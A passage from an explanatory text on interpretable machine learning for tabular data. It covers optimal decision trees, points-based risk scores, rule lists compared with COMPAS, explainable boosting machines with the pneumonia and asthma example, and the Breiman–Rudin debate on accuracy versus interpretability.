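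Not all tabular foundation models work this way. Biloš and colleagues found that TabPFNv2 behaves more like a weighted vote over a handful of stored rows, at one layer of the network. Using that vote alone as the prediction gave 80.4% accuracy, compared with 85.4% for the whole model. Yet the five nearest neighbours in its final embedding predicted the right label only 54.7% of the time. An analyst who presented those neighbours as the reason for a TabPFNv2 prediction would often be showing cases that had little to do with it. KernelICL does not have this problem, because its predictions are weighted votes over the cases it lists.

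TICL3's results may be evidence of the same grouping by answer. When Eisenberg and colleagues left out the shared model and fitted only a local one to each set of 400 neighbours, the explanations for 32% of cases had a coefficient of zero for every feature. The prediction for those cases was the weighted average of TabICLv2's predictions for the neighbours. A penalty on large coefficients is partly responsible, but the choice of neighbours probably is too. If the network predicted nearly the same thing for all of them, the features have almost no differences in prediction to explain.

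Hiding each training row's own label removes the most direct form of the problem. Ye, Liu and Chao (2025), in *A Closer Look at TabPFN v2*, split the training rows into groups and computed each group's embeddings using only the other groups' labels. TICL3 does the same, as does *TabOmics* (2026), which describes a foundation model for biological data. KernelICL processes its stored rows a second time without labels, but the labelled copies are still among its inputs, so a row's embedding can still reflect its own outcome. Even when a row's own label is fully hidden, the other rows' labels affect its embedding. Ye, Liu and Chao found that TabPFN v2's embeddings separated the labels almost completely even with each row's own label hidden.

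Any distance that predicts well must bring cases with the same label together, so it is reasonable that NCA's formula rewards this. The neighbours should also have more in common than the label, and plots of ModernNCA's embeddings suggest that they can. Ye and colleagues found that cases with the same label formed several separate clusters, whereas a related method often pushed them all into one. Different clusters of defaulters could correspond to different routes into default, and a lender would then learn something from a neighbour in the right cluster that the prediction alone does not show.

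A lender could test this by showing loan officers two lists of past borrowers. One would contain the applicant's nearest neighbours according to the network, and the other would be drawn at random from borrowers to whom the network gave the same chance of default as the applicant. If the officers found the borrowers on the first list no more similar to the applicant than those on the second, the neighbours would provide no useful information beyond the predicted probability. Neither Miftachov and colleagues nor Eisenberg and colleagues made such a comparison.

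## Small decision trees and points-based scores

A lender who can't interpret an embedding can choose a model that doesn't use distance. A small decision tree or a points-based score is a single rule for all applicants, short enough to print on one page. A tree also keeps some case-level information, because each leaf predicts the most common label among the past cases that fall into it, and the lender can look those cases up. Small trees are usually criticised as not accurate enough, and part of that problem came from the way computers built them.

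### Greedy trees

Since the 1980s, most programs for building trees, such as CART and C4.5, have worked greedily. They try every possible question on the whole table, keep the one that best separates the labels, then repeat this within each branch. They never go back to change an earlier question. This is fast, but the question that best separates the labels on its own may not belong in the best tree.

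Suppose a rural lender has records of 400 past loans, with invented figures.

| Income | Payments due | Loans | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Monthly | 100 | repaid |
| Steady | After harvest | 100 | defaulted |
| Seasonal | Monthly | 100 | defaulted |
| Seasonal | After harvest | 100 | repaid |

Half of the 400 loans ended in default. Borrowers defaulted when exactly one of two conditions held (seasonal income or payments after harvest), which is called an exclusive-or pattern. Splitting the loans by income alone, or by payment schedule alone, still leaves half of each group in default. A greedy program that requires each split to bring an improvement therefore stops before splitting, with a model that is right half the time. If an irrelevant column, such as the weekday of the application, happens to separate the labels slightly, the program will split on that first. A tree that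 splits by income and then by schedule classifies all 400 loans correctly.

Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025) prove in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* that for any limit on depth, there is data on which greedy trees stay close to 50% accuracy while a better search gets almost everything right. Differences on real data are rarely so large. Citing earlier comparisons, Babbar and colleagues put the average gap between greedy and optimal trees at one to two percentage points, though it reached ten on some datasets.

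Greedy trees can also be larger than necessary, because a poor early question means more questions are needed later. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) shows a 16-leaf tree that CART built for a standard test problem, next to a nine-leaf tree from an optimal method. *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* (Kiossou, Schaus and Nijssen, 2026) summarises earlier findings that greedy trees are larger than optimal ones on average, or less accurate on new cases if both have the same depth limit.

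### Searching all the trees

Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, introduced GOSDT, a program that looks for the tree with the lowest value of

error + λ × number of leaves

Here the error is the share of training cases the tree gets wrong, and λ is a penalty the analyst chooses. With λ = 0.01, one more leaf counts as much as misclassifying 1% of the cases. In a table of 10,000 loans, a question that leads straight to two leaves must therefore correct at least 100 errors to be worth keeping.

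An early question that corrects no errors can still belong in the best tree if later questions make up for it. For the rural lender, a tree with a single leaf scores 0.50 + 0.01 = 0.51. Splitting by income alone raises the score to 0.50 + 0.02 = 0.52, which is worse, but the full four-leaf tree scores 0.00 + 0.04 = 0.04.

There are far too many possible trees to test one by one, so GOSDT rules out large groups of them. Suppose the best tree so far has five leaves and an error of 20%, for a total of 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. GOSDT then considers a partial tree with three leaves, two of which are final and already misclassify 23% of all cases. Even if the rest of the tree made no errors, the total would be at least 0.23 + 0.03 = 0.26. GOSDT can therefore discard this partial tree and every larger tree that keeps those two leaves.

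Other shortcuts reduce the search further. If 100 borrowers have identical records and 40 of them defaulted, every tree must get at least 40 wrong, so the computer can add those errors to its estimate in advance. Asking about income and then debt leads to the same group of borrowers as asking in the reverse order, so GOSDT solves the problem for that group only once. *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2019), which describes GOSDT's predecessor, proves that every question in an optimal tree must apply to at least 2λ of the cases, or 200 of the 10,000 loans in this example.

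When GOSDT finishes its search, it has proved that no other tree scores better on the training data with that penalty, but the proof does not extend to new cases. If the analyst stops the search early, GOSDT reports how far from optimal its best tree could be, which greedy programs can't do.

The gain in accuracy does not make optimal trees harder to read than greedy ones, because only the search has become more complicated. Optimal trees also often have fewer leaves. By contrast, every improvement to the distance in k-NN added something to the model itself.

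The drawback is computing time. Lin and colleagues report that GOSDT easily handles tens of thousands of rows but works best with a small or medium number of features. In 2021, *Interpretable Machine Learning* put the limits of such methods at thousands of rows and tens of yes-or-no features for a search that finishes within about ten minutes. Depth matters even more, because the number of subproblems in the worst case grows like (2k)ᵈ for k yes-or-no features and depth d, according to Babbar and colleagues. With 100 features, that is 40,000 subproblems at depth two and 320 billion at depth five.

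*Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) saves time by guiding GOSDT with guesses from a black box, a set of boosted trees. In tests on two datasets, the guided version generally reached a given accuracy sooner than a commercial program for optimal trees. The final tree makes its predictions without the boosted trees, so people can read it without understanding them.

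### SPLIT and its successors

Babbar and colleagues found that most of the harm from greedy choices occurs near the top of a tree. Close to the leaves, few questions remain and the greedy choice is usually about as good as the optimal one. Their program, SPLIT, therefore searches all combinations of questions only down to a certain depth and uses greedy choices below it. Once it has chosen the upper part, it replaces the greedy lower parts with optimal ones.

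In the main tests, trees could be five levels deep and SPLIT searched the top two exhaustively. On data about bicycle rentals in Washington, DC, SPLIT took about ten seconds, GOSDT took about 1,000, and a faster variant of SPLIT called LicketySPLIT took about one. The trees had similar error and size. Across the datasets, SPLIT was often more than 100 times faster than its competitors. For the rural lender, searching just the top level would be enough, because if the first question is about income or schedule, choosing the second greedily completes the perfect tree.

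Work on faster searches continued in 2026. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) extends an approach like LicketySPLIT's to return a whole set of near-optimal trees. *Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction* (Tu and Fan, 2026) saves time by merging identical rows. A search that uses only ten yes-or-no features and two labels has at most 2,048 different rows, however many cases the table holds. In tests on five datasets, this merging made an exact program up to 121 times faster without changing which tree is best. For tables with many features, Tu and Fan search a small set of features and revise the set repeatedly. The resulting tree is optimal for the chosen features but not necessarily for the whole table.

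Kiossou and colleagues work on numerical features such as income, for which exact search is usually practical only to a depth of three or four. An earlier exact program finishes the left side of a tree before starting the right, so stopping it early may produce a lopsided tree that is worse than a greedy one. Their version starts from greedy choices and gradually allows more departures from them. It can return a good tree at any time, and still finds the best one if it runs long enough.

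### Points-based scores

A points-based score is a linear model with few features and small whole-number weights. The user adds up the points and looks up the total in a table of risks. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) traces such scores back to 1928, when Ernest Burgess rated prisoners from 0 to 21 to predict success on parole. Doctors use one called CHADS₂ to estimate the risk of stroke in people with an irregular heartbeat. It gives two points for a past stroke and one each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older.

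Experts used to choose the points themselves or round the weights of a logistic regression. Rounding can do a lot of harm. Weights of 1.45, 0.87, 0.83 and 0.47 become 1, 1, 1 and 0, which removes the fourth feature and gives the other three equal weight. Multiplying the weights by three before rounding gives 4, 3, 2 and 1, which keeps much more of the original pattern. The table of risks then corrects for the multiplication.

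*Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016) describes RiskSLIM, a program that searches directly for the best whole-number weights. This problem is NP-hard, and the program can be slow. In tests by Liu and colleagues with a 15-minute limit, it could not finish scores with more than one feature on a credit dataset. Their program, FasterRisk, finishes within minutes but does not guarantee the best score. It builds a model one feature at a time while keeping several candidates, swaps features to find alternatives that are nearly as good, and then tries many multipliers before rounding. In their tests, it was more accurate than RiskSLIM, even when RiskSLIM ran for an hour.

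One of its scores estimates the risk that a breast lesion is malignant, for patients having a biopsy.

| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Oval shape | −2 |
| Irregular shape | +4 |
| Circumscribed (well-defined) margin | −5 |
| Spiculated (spiky) margin | +2 |
| Age 60 or over | +3 |

| Total | −7 | −4 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 6.0% | 13.8% | 28.6% | 35.2% | 50.0% | 64.8% | 71.4% |

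A 65-year-old with an oval lesion and a circumscribed margin gets −2 − 5 + 3 = −4 points, a risk of 13.8%. If the lesion were irregular instead of oval, the total would be 4 − 5 + 3 = 2 and the risk 50%. Anyone can work out such counterfactuals mentally, whereas finding the closest one for a k-NN model can be an NP-complete problem. The risks in the table follow a logistic curve, so each extra point multiplies the odds of malignancy by about 1.36.

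This score had an AUC of 0.853 on held-back patients. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random positive case, here a malignant lesion, than to a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### Two scores in medicine

Researchers used RiskSLIM to build 2HELPS2B, a score for predicting seizures in intensive care. It adds one point for a past seizure and up to six for patterns in an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. A total of zero means a seizure risk below 5%, one point means about 12%, and two or more mean over 25%. The score also guides how long to keep monitoring a patient, from one hour to 24.

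*Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* (Hsiao, Chang and colleagues, 2025) applied the score to short recordings at a hospital in Taiwan. Seizures followed 12% of the recordings that scored one point and all five that scored four or more. All 86 recordings that were followed by a seizure within 24 hours scored at least one point. However, the most common item by far was a past seizure, which doctors would consider anyway.

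Wiranto, Setiawan and colleagues (2026), in *Development of Alzheimer’s disease risk score for future integrated primary care*, used FasterRisk to build a five-line score from three kinds of cognitive test and a questionnaire about daily life. Its AUC was 0.892 on held-back participants from the same study. This slightly overstates the score's performance, because it was the highest AUC among ten scores tested on those participants. In 4,876 people from a separate study, the AUC was about 0.80.

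That second test included both people with normal cognition and people with mild impairment. Within each group, the AUC was only about 0.71. Wiranto and colleagues regard this as good evidence that the score detects early signs of the disease. But the drop from 0.80 also suggests that some of the score's apparent accuracy comes from identifying who is already impaired, which a doctor would often know without it.

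### A rule list for predicting reoffending

A rule list is a tree with one long branch. The computer checks the rules in order, and the first one that fits determines the prediction. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) introduced CORELS, which uses a search like GOSDT's to find the best list, with a penalty for each rule. The paper's best-known test compared CORELS with COMPAS, a proprietary program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending.

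The data came from the news organisation ProPublica, which had argued that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. It covers people in Broward County, Florida, who received a COMPAS score before trial in 2013 and 2014. Angelino and colleagues used 6,907 complete records, and the label was whether the person faced a new charge within two years. A typical list from CORELS reads:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict reoffending.
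2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict reoffending.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict reoffending.
4. Otherwise, predict no reoffending.

These lists were right for an average of 66.5% of people left out of the training data, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS, which asks more than 130 questions. Random forests, boosted trees and several other methods were not more accurate by a statistically significant margin. On this evidence, courts have little reason to pay for a secret model if three readable rules predict as well.

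It is weaker evidence that simple models are accurate enough in general. About 46% of the people reoffended by this definition, so predicting that nobody would reoffend is right 54% of the time. If even the most flexible methods reach only about 66%, the records may contain too little information for any model to do much better. Angelino and colleagues write that justice data does not currently support highly accurate predictions. The methods did differ on another dataset, about weapons found in New York police stops. Logistic regression and two more complex methods found the most weapons but also raised the most false alarms, while CORELS found fewer weapons and raised relatively few false alarms.

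The comparison with COMPAS also favours CORELS somewhat. CORELS learned from Broward County's records, with the two-year outcome as its label, whereas the COMPAS scores already existed. Angelino and colleagues also counted any COMPAS score above four, on a scale of one to ten, as a prediction of reoffending, which discards most of the detail in the scores.

Every model tested on this data is affected by a flaw in the label, which records new charges rather than new crimes. Some crimes never lead to a charge, and some people who are charged are innocent. If police watch certain neighbourhoods more closely, people there will appear to reoffend more often, and a model will learn that pattern. A readable model does not correct the data, but it makes the consequences easier to discuss. CORELS and COMPAS both wrongly predicted reoffending more often for black people than for white people, although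 the CORELS lists never used race, even when it was available. Angelino and colleagues could find a likely explanation in the rules, which used age and prior offences. Black people in this dataset tended to be younger and had more prior offences on average (4.4, compared with 2.6). Because the rules are visible, people can debate whether a court should use age and prior offences in this way.

### Unstable rules and sharp cut-offs

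A small change in the data can change a decision tree's rules. Suppose a question about debt misclassifies 1,500 loans and a question about income misclassifies 1,502. Correcting three records could make income the better choice, and everything below that question might change. Searching all the trees does not prevent this, because the best tree can be only slightly more accurate than the next best.

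The CORELS lists were fairly stable. Angelino and colleagues repeated the analysis ten times, holding back a different tenth of the records each time. Seven runs produced essentially the list above, and the other three added a rule predicting reoffending for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences. The prediction for a 24-year-old with two prior offences therefore depended on which records the computer learned from. With a smaller penalty, the lists became longer and less stable.

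Even the same data can support different scores. Liu and colleagues publish a second score for breast lesions, built from the same patients, which drops the item for oval shape and adds a point for being 45 or over. Its AUC on held-back patients is 0.859, almost the same as the first score's, but it gives the 65-year-old in the earlier example a risk of 21.9% instead of 13.8%. A doctor with only one of these scores would not know that a similarly accurate one gives a different risk.

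Numerical features are also difficult because the computer must turn them into yes-or-no questions, such as whether income exceeds $40,000. A column with 10,000 different incomes allows 9,999 such cut-offs, which slows the search enormously. Some programs save time by considering only cut-offs between neighbouring cases with different labels, but Lin and colleagues constructed a two-feature dataset where this lowered the best possible training accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%.

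Cut-offs also produce sudden jumps in predictions. The first breast score gives a patient with an oval, circumscribed lesion a risk of 6.0% at age 59 and 13.8% at 60. More cut-offs would make the jumps smaller but the score longer. Liu and colleagues point out that a score with every possible cut-off is a flexible additive model. The points for age then form a curve of many small steps, which is easier to read as a graph than as a list.

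## Additive models with one curve per feature

To score a case with an additive model, the computer reads one value off each feature's curve and adds the values together, sometimes with extra terms for a few pairs of features:

score = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

Here x₁ is the first feature, f₁ is its curve, and f₁₂ is a grid of values for one pair of features. If the label is yes or no, the score is the logarithm of the odds, and the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−score)).

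The statisticians Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced these models in the 1980s, using smooth curves. Smoothness is a drawback when a risk changes suddenly. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from intensive care, where the risk of death falls sharply at exactly 332 on a measure of how well patients take up oxygen. Healthier patients usually don't get this test, and whoever prepared the data had filled in their missing results with the average, 332. Curves built from small decision trees showed the drop, but a smooth curve could not, and it underestimated the risk for patients with results between about 300 and 600.

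### How an Explainable Boosting Machine learns its curves

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) builds its curves from trees. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, released it as part of a free Microsoft software package. Suppose a lender wants to predict how many dollars each borrower will leave unpaid, and the average is $1,000. Training then goes as follows:

1. The program starts by predicting $1,000 for everyone.
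2. It grows a tiny tree on debt alone. Say half of the borrowers have debts above 30% of income and leave $1,600 unpaid on average, while the other half leave $400. The tree finds errors of +$600 and −$600.
3. The program corrects only a small fraction of these errors. With a learning rate of 0.01, it moves the predictions by $6 each way.
4. It grows another tree on income alone to predict the errors that remain, then one on years in the job, and so on through the features.
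5. It returns to debt and repeats the cycle thousands of times.
6. It adds up all the trees for debt into one curve, and does the same for every other feature.

*Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (2021) explains that ordinary boosted trees search all the features for the best next split, so a single tree can mix several features. Each tree in an EBM uses only one feature, so the trees for that feature add up to a single curve. For the best results, Nori and colleagues recommend 5,000 rounds at a learning rate of 0.01. With 20 features, that makes 100,000 trees, which the reader sees as 20 curves.

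After fitting the curves, the program checks which pairs of features would best predict the remaining errors and adds the most useful pairs as grids, which people can view as heat maps. In the earlier example of the rural lender, default depended on the combination of income type and payment schedule. Both curves would be flat, and every borrower would get a risk of 50%. With a single four-cell grid for that pair, the model would classify all 400 loans correctly.

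### The pneumonia study

In the mid-1990s, a research project in the United States tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. It compared methods including logistic regression, rules, neural networks and k-NN, according to slides by the computer scientist Rich Caruana (2017). Neural networks were the most accurate. But one of the readable rules linked asthma to a lower risk of death.

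Pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than others because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well. A model that used this pattern to decide whom to send home would have endangered patients with asthma. The researchers knew several ways to correct a neural network for asthma, but they could not tell what other patterns of this kind it had learned. They chose logistic regression instead because they could change its asthma weight by hand, even though its AUC on one dataset was 0.77, compared with 0.86 for the neural network.

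Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), using an additive model of the kind the EBM implements and another of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features. Their model has 56 terms, 46 of them curves and the other ten chosen from the 1,035 possible pairs of features. Its constant is about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk of death. The calculation below is for an 86-year-old with a very high fever and low blood pressure, and assumes that the other 53 terms add up to zero.

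| Term | Patient's value | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | – | −2.20 |
| Age | 86 | +0.35 |
| Temperature | above 41.5°C | about +1.00 |
| Diastolic blood pressure | between 20 and 50 | about +1.00 |
| Total | | 0.15 |

The probability is 1/(1 + e^(−0.15)), or 54%. The age curve is at −0.27 for everyone under 50, so a 40-year-old with the same fever and blood pressure would score −0.47, a risk of 38%. The contributions add up as scores, not percentages, so one extra point raises a 10% risk to 23%, but a 54% risk to 76%.

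On held-back patients, the model had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees, 0.846 for random forests and 0.843 for logistic regression. These differences are small. More importantly, the asthma term again lowered the predicted risk, and this time the effect was visible in an accurate model. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, which the 1990s project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that, as with asthma, the cause is earlier and more aggressive care.

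An analyst can remove the asthma term by setting it to zero. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so this doesn't bias the predictions as a whole. A doctor can also redraw the term so that asthma raises the risk, but the records contain few patients with asthma who went without intensive care, so there is little evidence for how far to raise it. Whether the term needs editing depends on what the model is for. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers the original model suitable for health insurers, who need to predict what happens under the usual care, but not for decisions about treatment.

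### The FICO challenge

In 2018 FICO, the credit-scoring company, challenged researchers to build an explainable model of the risk that a borrower would default. It supplied about 10,000 applications for home equity credit lines, each with 23 features, and the models had to predict whether the applicant had fallen at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. The rules allowed a black box with explanations, but Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018) submitted an additive model, described in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*. FICO gave the entry its recognition award.

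The team sorted the features into ten groups of one to four. For example, one group covers missed payments. The model's first layer adds up the curves within each group and turns each total into a probability of default. The second layer takes a weighted sum of the ten probabilities and turns that into a final probability. Each group therefore works as a small model that a person can check separately.

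FICO also required some features to affect the risk in only one direction. One feature, the external risk estimate, summarises other risk markers, and a higher value should never raise the predicted risk. The team built its curve from steps:

| Step | Points |
|---|---|
| Any recorded value | −1.094 |
| Below 81 | +0.768 |
| Below 76 | +0.595 |
| Below 71 | +0.748 |
| Below 64 | +0.782 |

Someone with an estimate of 33 gets all five, which total 1.799, while someone with an estimate of 78 gets only the first two, which total −0.326. None of the last four could become negative in training, so the curve can never rise as the estimate increases.

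A fuller account by the same team, *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021), compares the model with many others, averaging results over ten held-back parts of the data. The AUC here is the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. Unlike accuracy, it doesn't depend on the risk level at which a lender refuses a loan.

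| Model | Input | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model | steps | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| Single-layer additive model | steps | 73.6% | 0.805 |
| XGBoost | steps | 73.2% | 0.800 |
| Two-layer neural network | steps | 73.1% | 0.800 |
| Logistic regression | steps | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| XGBoost | original features | 70.9% | 0.782 |
| Logistic regression | original features | 69.9% | 0.771 |
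| Two-layer neural network | original features | 68.4% | 0.750 |

The additive model's lead over the best black boxes is well within the variation between test sets, which was about two percentage points. But the comparison does show that making the model readable did not reduce accuracy here, even with the restriction on direction. The second layer added almost nothing to accuracy, so its main benefit is to organise the 23 curves into ten groups.

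The choice of input mattered more than the choice of model. The black boxes came this close to the additive models only after the team gave them the same yes-or-no steps as input. The original columns record missing values as −7, −8 or −9, which a linear model or a neural network treats as ordinary numbers. This may explain part of the difference. As with the data on reoffending, the similar scores may also mean that the records contain little more information that any model could use. Chen and colleagues say these borrowers seem particularly hard to predict.

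### Features that share an effect

When two features carry the same information, the model can divide their effect between the two curves in many ways. Suppose a table contains both monthly salary and annual income, and earning $10,000 more a year should lower the risk score by one point. The income curve can account for the whole point, or each curve can account for half. The income curve could also lower the score by three points while the salary curve raises it by two. All three models make identical predictions, but in the last one a higher salary seems to make default more likely.

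Statisticians call this problem concurvity, and it can arise even when two features are uncorrelated. In *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023) generated one feature from random numbers centred on zero, and set both the second feature and the label to its absolute value. The two features are uncorrelated, but a V-shaped curve for the first predicts the label exactly as well as a straight line for the second. An additive model made of small neural networks used both features, and their contributions had a correlation of 0.92. Adding a penalty for correlated contributions reduced this to −0.03 with almost no loss of accuracy.

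The training procedure also affects how a model divides an effect among features. In the example of unpaid dollars, suppose income divides the borrowers into the same two halves as debt. An EBM with a learning rate of 0.01 alternates between the two features and attributes about $302 of the $600 to debt and $298 to income. With a learning rate of 1, it would attribute all $600 to debt only because debt came first. If the program always picked the more useful feature instead of alternating, and income predicted unpaid dollars slightly less accurately than debt did, it would again attribute nearly all of the $600 to debt.

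Chang and colleagues trained two versions of the EBM on the Broward County records, one that cycled through the features in turn and one that always picked the most useful feature. Their overall errors differed by only 0.5%, but the first version showed a clear effect of race on the predicted risk of reoffending, while the second showed almost none. A reader of the second model might conclude that the data contained no racial bias, when correlated features could have absorbed the effect. The second version also had a 6% larger error for Asian defendants, although there were only 31 of them. Chang and colleagues recommend cycling through the features when the aim is to find bias. The current version of InterpretML mixes the two approaches by default, and users must set the greedy ratio option to zero to train models as versions up to 0.5.0 did.

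Dividing an effect evenly is still only a convention. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, generated a label that depended directly on three features, then replaced one of them with a feature that influenced the label only indirectly. The typical error rose from 0.528 to 0.539, about as much as it varied between runs, so accuracy was of little use in identifying the correct set of curves. A penalty like the one Siems and colleagues propose selects one set, but not necessarily the correct one. Zhang and colleagues suggest showing experts several models of similar accuracy instead.

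Shared effects also make editing less reliable. If the pneumonia records had included asthma medication, part of the misleading benefit could have ended up in that feature's curve, and setting the asthma term to zero would not have removed it. Deleting the asthma column and retraining could be worse, because the medication curve might then absorb the whole effect. In both cases the curves would show exactly how the model makes its predictions, and would mislead only readers who took them for the effect of asthma itself.

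### Larger combinations and thousands of curves

An additive model with only pairwise terms can't represent a pattern that depends on three features together. Suppose the rural lender's borrowers default when an odd number of three conditions hold: seasonal income, payments after harvest and rented land. If all eight combinations are equally common, half of the borrowers default in any group defined by one or two of these conditions, so every curve and heat map is flat and the model is right half the time. A tree with eight leaves classifies every borrower correctly. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) notes that EBMs can include terms for three features, but the software doesn't display them in its overview of the model. *Interpretable Machine Learning* recommends additive models for numerical data with at most pairwise interactions, and trees for categorical data with more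 complex interactions.

Real tables rarely contain patterns as extreme as this one, and additive models do fairly well in benchmarks. But they are hard to inspect when a table has many features. Caruana and colleagues also predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using records of about 196,000 patients with 3,956 features. The model's AUC was 0.783, practically the same as for boosted trees, but it had more than 4,000 terms, which is too many graphs for anyone to check for another pattern like the one for asthma.

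Caruana and colleagues suggest sorting the terms by how much they contribute to one patient's score, and say that often fewer than 100 matter. They show the six largest for a patient with a 93% risk, four of which count recent or past hospital stays. Together, these six add about 1.5 points to the score, less than a third of the roughly 5 points between the average risk of 9% and this patient's 93%.

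### Adding up features that a network invented

An additive model can use features created by a neural network instead of the table's own columns. Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) do this in *XNNTAB*. They first train an ordinary network to predict the label. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, then turns the numbers in the first network's last hidden layer into a new set of features. A penalty keeps most of these features at zero for any one case. The prediction depends on a weighted sum of the features.

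The features have no names at this stage. For each one, a separate program finds the training cases that activate it most strongly and searches for a short rule that describes them. In a census table used to predict who earns a high income, one rule describes people who are not married, are below 13 on the education scale, and have capital gains of at most $8,028. The rules are easy to read, with an average of 2.4 conditions.

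XNNTab was more accurate than single decision trees on all seven datasets tested, and at least about as accurate as logistic regression. Its F1 score was within 0.02 of XGBoost's on six datasets and 0.06 lower on the seventh, which covers forest types. The average number of features active in a prediction ranged from about three, for identifying spam, to 115, for the forest data, so a person would need to read 115 rules to follow an average forest prediction.

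The rules are also incomplete. In the census table, one feature is strongly active for 978 people, but its rule (women aged 18 or under who work less than 25 hours a week) describes only 236 of them. For the other 742, the feature affects the prediction just as much, but the rule is misleading about why. The program finds no rule for some features, though they still affect the prediction. Elhadri and colleagues call the model fully interpretable but acknowledge that the rules are post hoc and not always complete.

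In an EBM, the curve for debt depends only on debt, so a lender can check it against the table. A person can also check the final sum in XNNTab, but to understand its terms they must rely on descriptions that may not fit the case at hand. Elhadri and colleagues did not compare XNNTab with an EBM, so it is unclear whether the network's features make it more accurate than ordinary curves would.

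## Why accurate simple models often exist

Several of the readable models described so far were about as accurate as black boxes on the same data. Short rule lists matched COMPAS at predicting reoffending, and additive models matched boosted trees on pneumonia deaths and FICO's loans. These could be lucky cases, or there could be a general reason to expect accurate readable models to exist. Researchers have argued about which is true since at least 2001.

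### Breiman's Occam dilemma

Leo Breiman, a co-author of the 1984 book that introduced CART trees, later developed random forests. Breiman (2001) gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. He concluded that accuracy generally requires more complex methods, and called this conflict the Occam dilemma, after the principle that simpler is better.

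Forests made fewer errors than single CART trees on all ten datasets he compared, though the size of the gap varied.

| Dataset | Single tree, test error | Forest, test error |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | 12.4% | 3.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1% | 6.2% |
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Glass types | 30.4% | 22.0% |
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% |

The forest's advantage was large for letters and digits, where almost perfect prediction is possible. It nearly disappeared for diabetes, where even the forest was wrong about a quarter of the time. The glass data doesn't fit this pattern, since both methods made many errors and the forest was still much better.

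Breiman argued that analysts should not settle for less accurate models, because their goal is accurate information, which they can also get by testing a black-box model. In one example, he used records of 155 hepatitis patients with 19 features. Predicting that everyone would survive was wrong for 20.6% of patients, logistic regression for 17.4%, and a forest for 12.3%. He then scrambled one feature at a time to see how much the forest's errors increased. Two closely related features stood out, and either one supplied nearly all of the forest's predictive power.

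His own figures also suggest that the first simple model was poor. A logistic regression with just one of those two features was wrong 15.7% of the time, less often than the version with all 19. The comparison makes the smaller model look somewhat better than it is, because the forest had chosen that feature using the same patients.

### Rudin's reply

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim is mainly about structured data with naturally meaningful features. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpretable models helped the team find and correct errors in the data, which improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did. Her evidence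 here comes from experience with her own projects, so it can't establish how common such cases are.

Rudin also argues that post hoc explanations can't be fully faithful. If an explanation reproduced everything a black box computes, people could use the explanation and discard the black box. An explanation that agrees with the black box in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%. Even an explanation that matches the black box's predictions may give the wrong reasons for them. For example, a rule based on race could closely imitate a model that uses only age and criminal record, because race is correlated with both.

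This argument counts against explanations that stand in for the whole model. Statements about a single prediction, such as the sufficient reasons that Barceló and colleagues compute for k-NN, can be exactly true without reproducing the rest of the model, but they leave most of it unexplained.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, draws her main argument from Breiman's own paper. He observed that many different models often predict about equally well, and called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four people give different accounts of the same crime. With 30 features, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five for a linear model. Many of these models usually have errors within 1% of the lowest, but they differ in which features they identify as important. Breiman took this as a warning against drawing conclusions from any one model.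 Rudin argues that if there are many good models, some are probably interpretable.

Rudin also thinks Breiman had a narrow idea of simplicity, limited to linear models and CART trees. Hers includes additive models and optimised trees that fit on a sheet of paper. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), made a similar objection in 2001. His scorecards performed equally well on test data with 27 to 36 borrower characteristics, and one slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman replied that this was an exception, but Rudin says it is the norm.

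### How many good models can include a simple one

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turn this idea into theorems. They define the Rashomon set as

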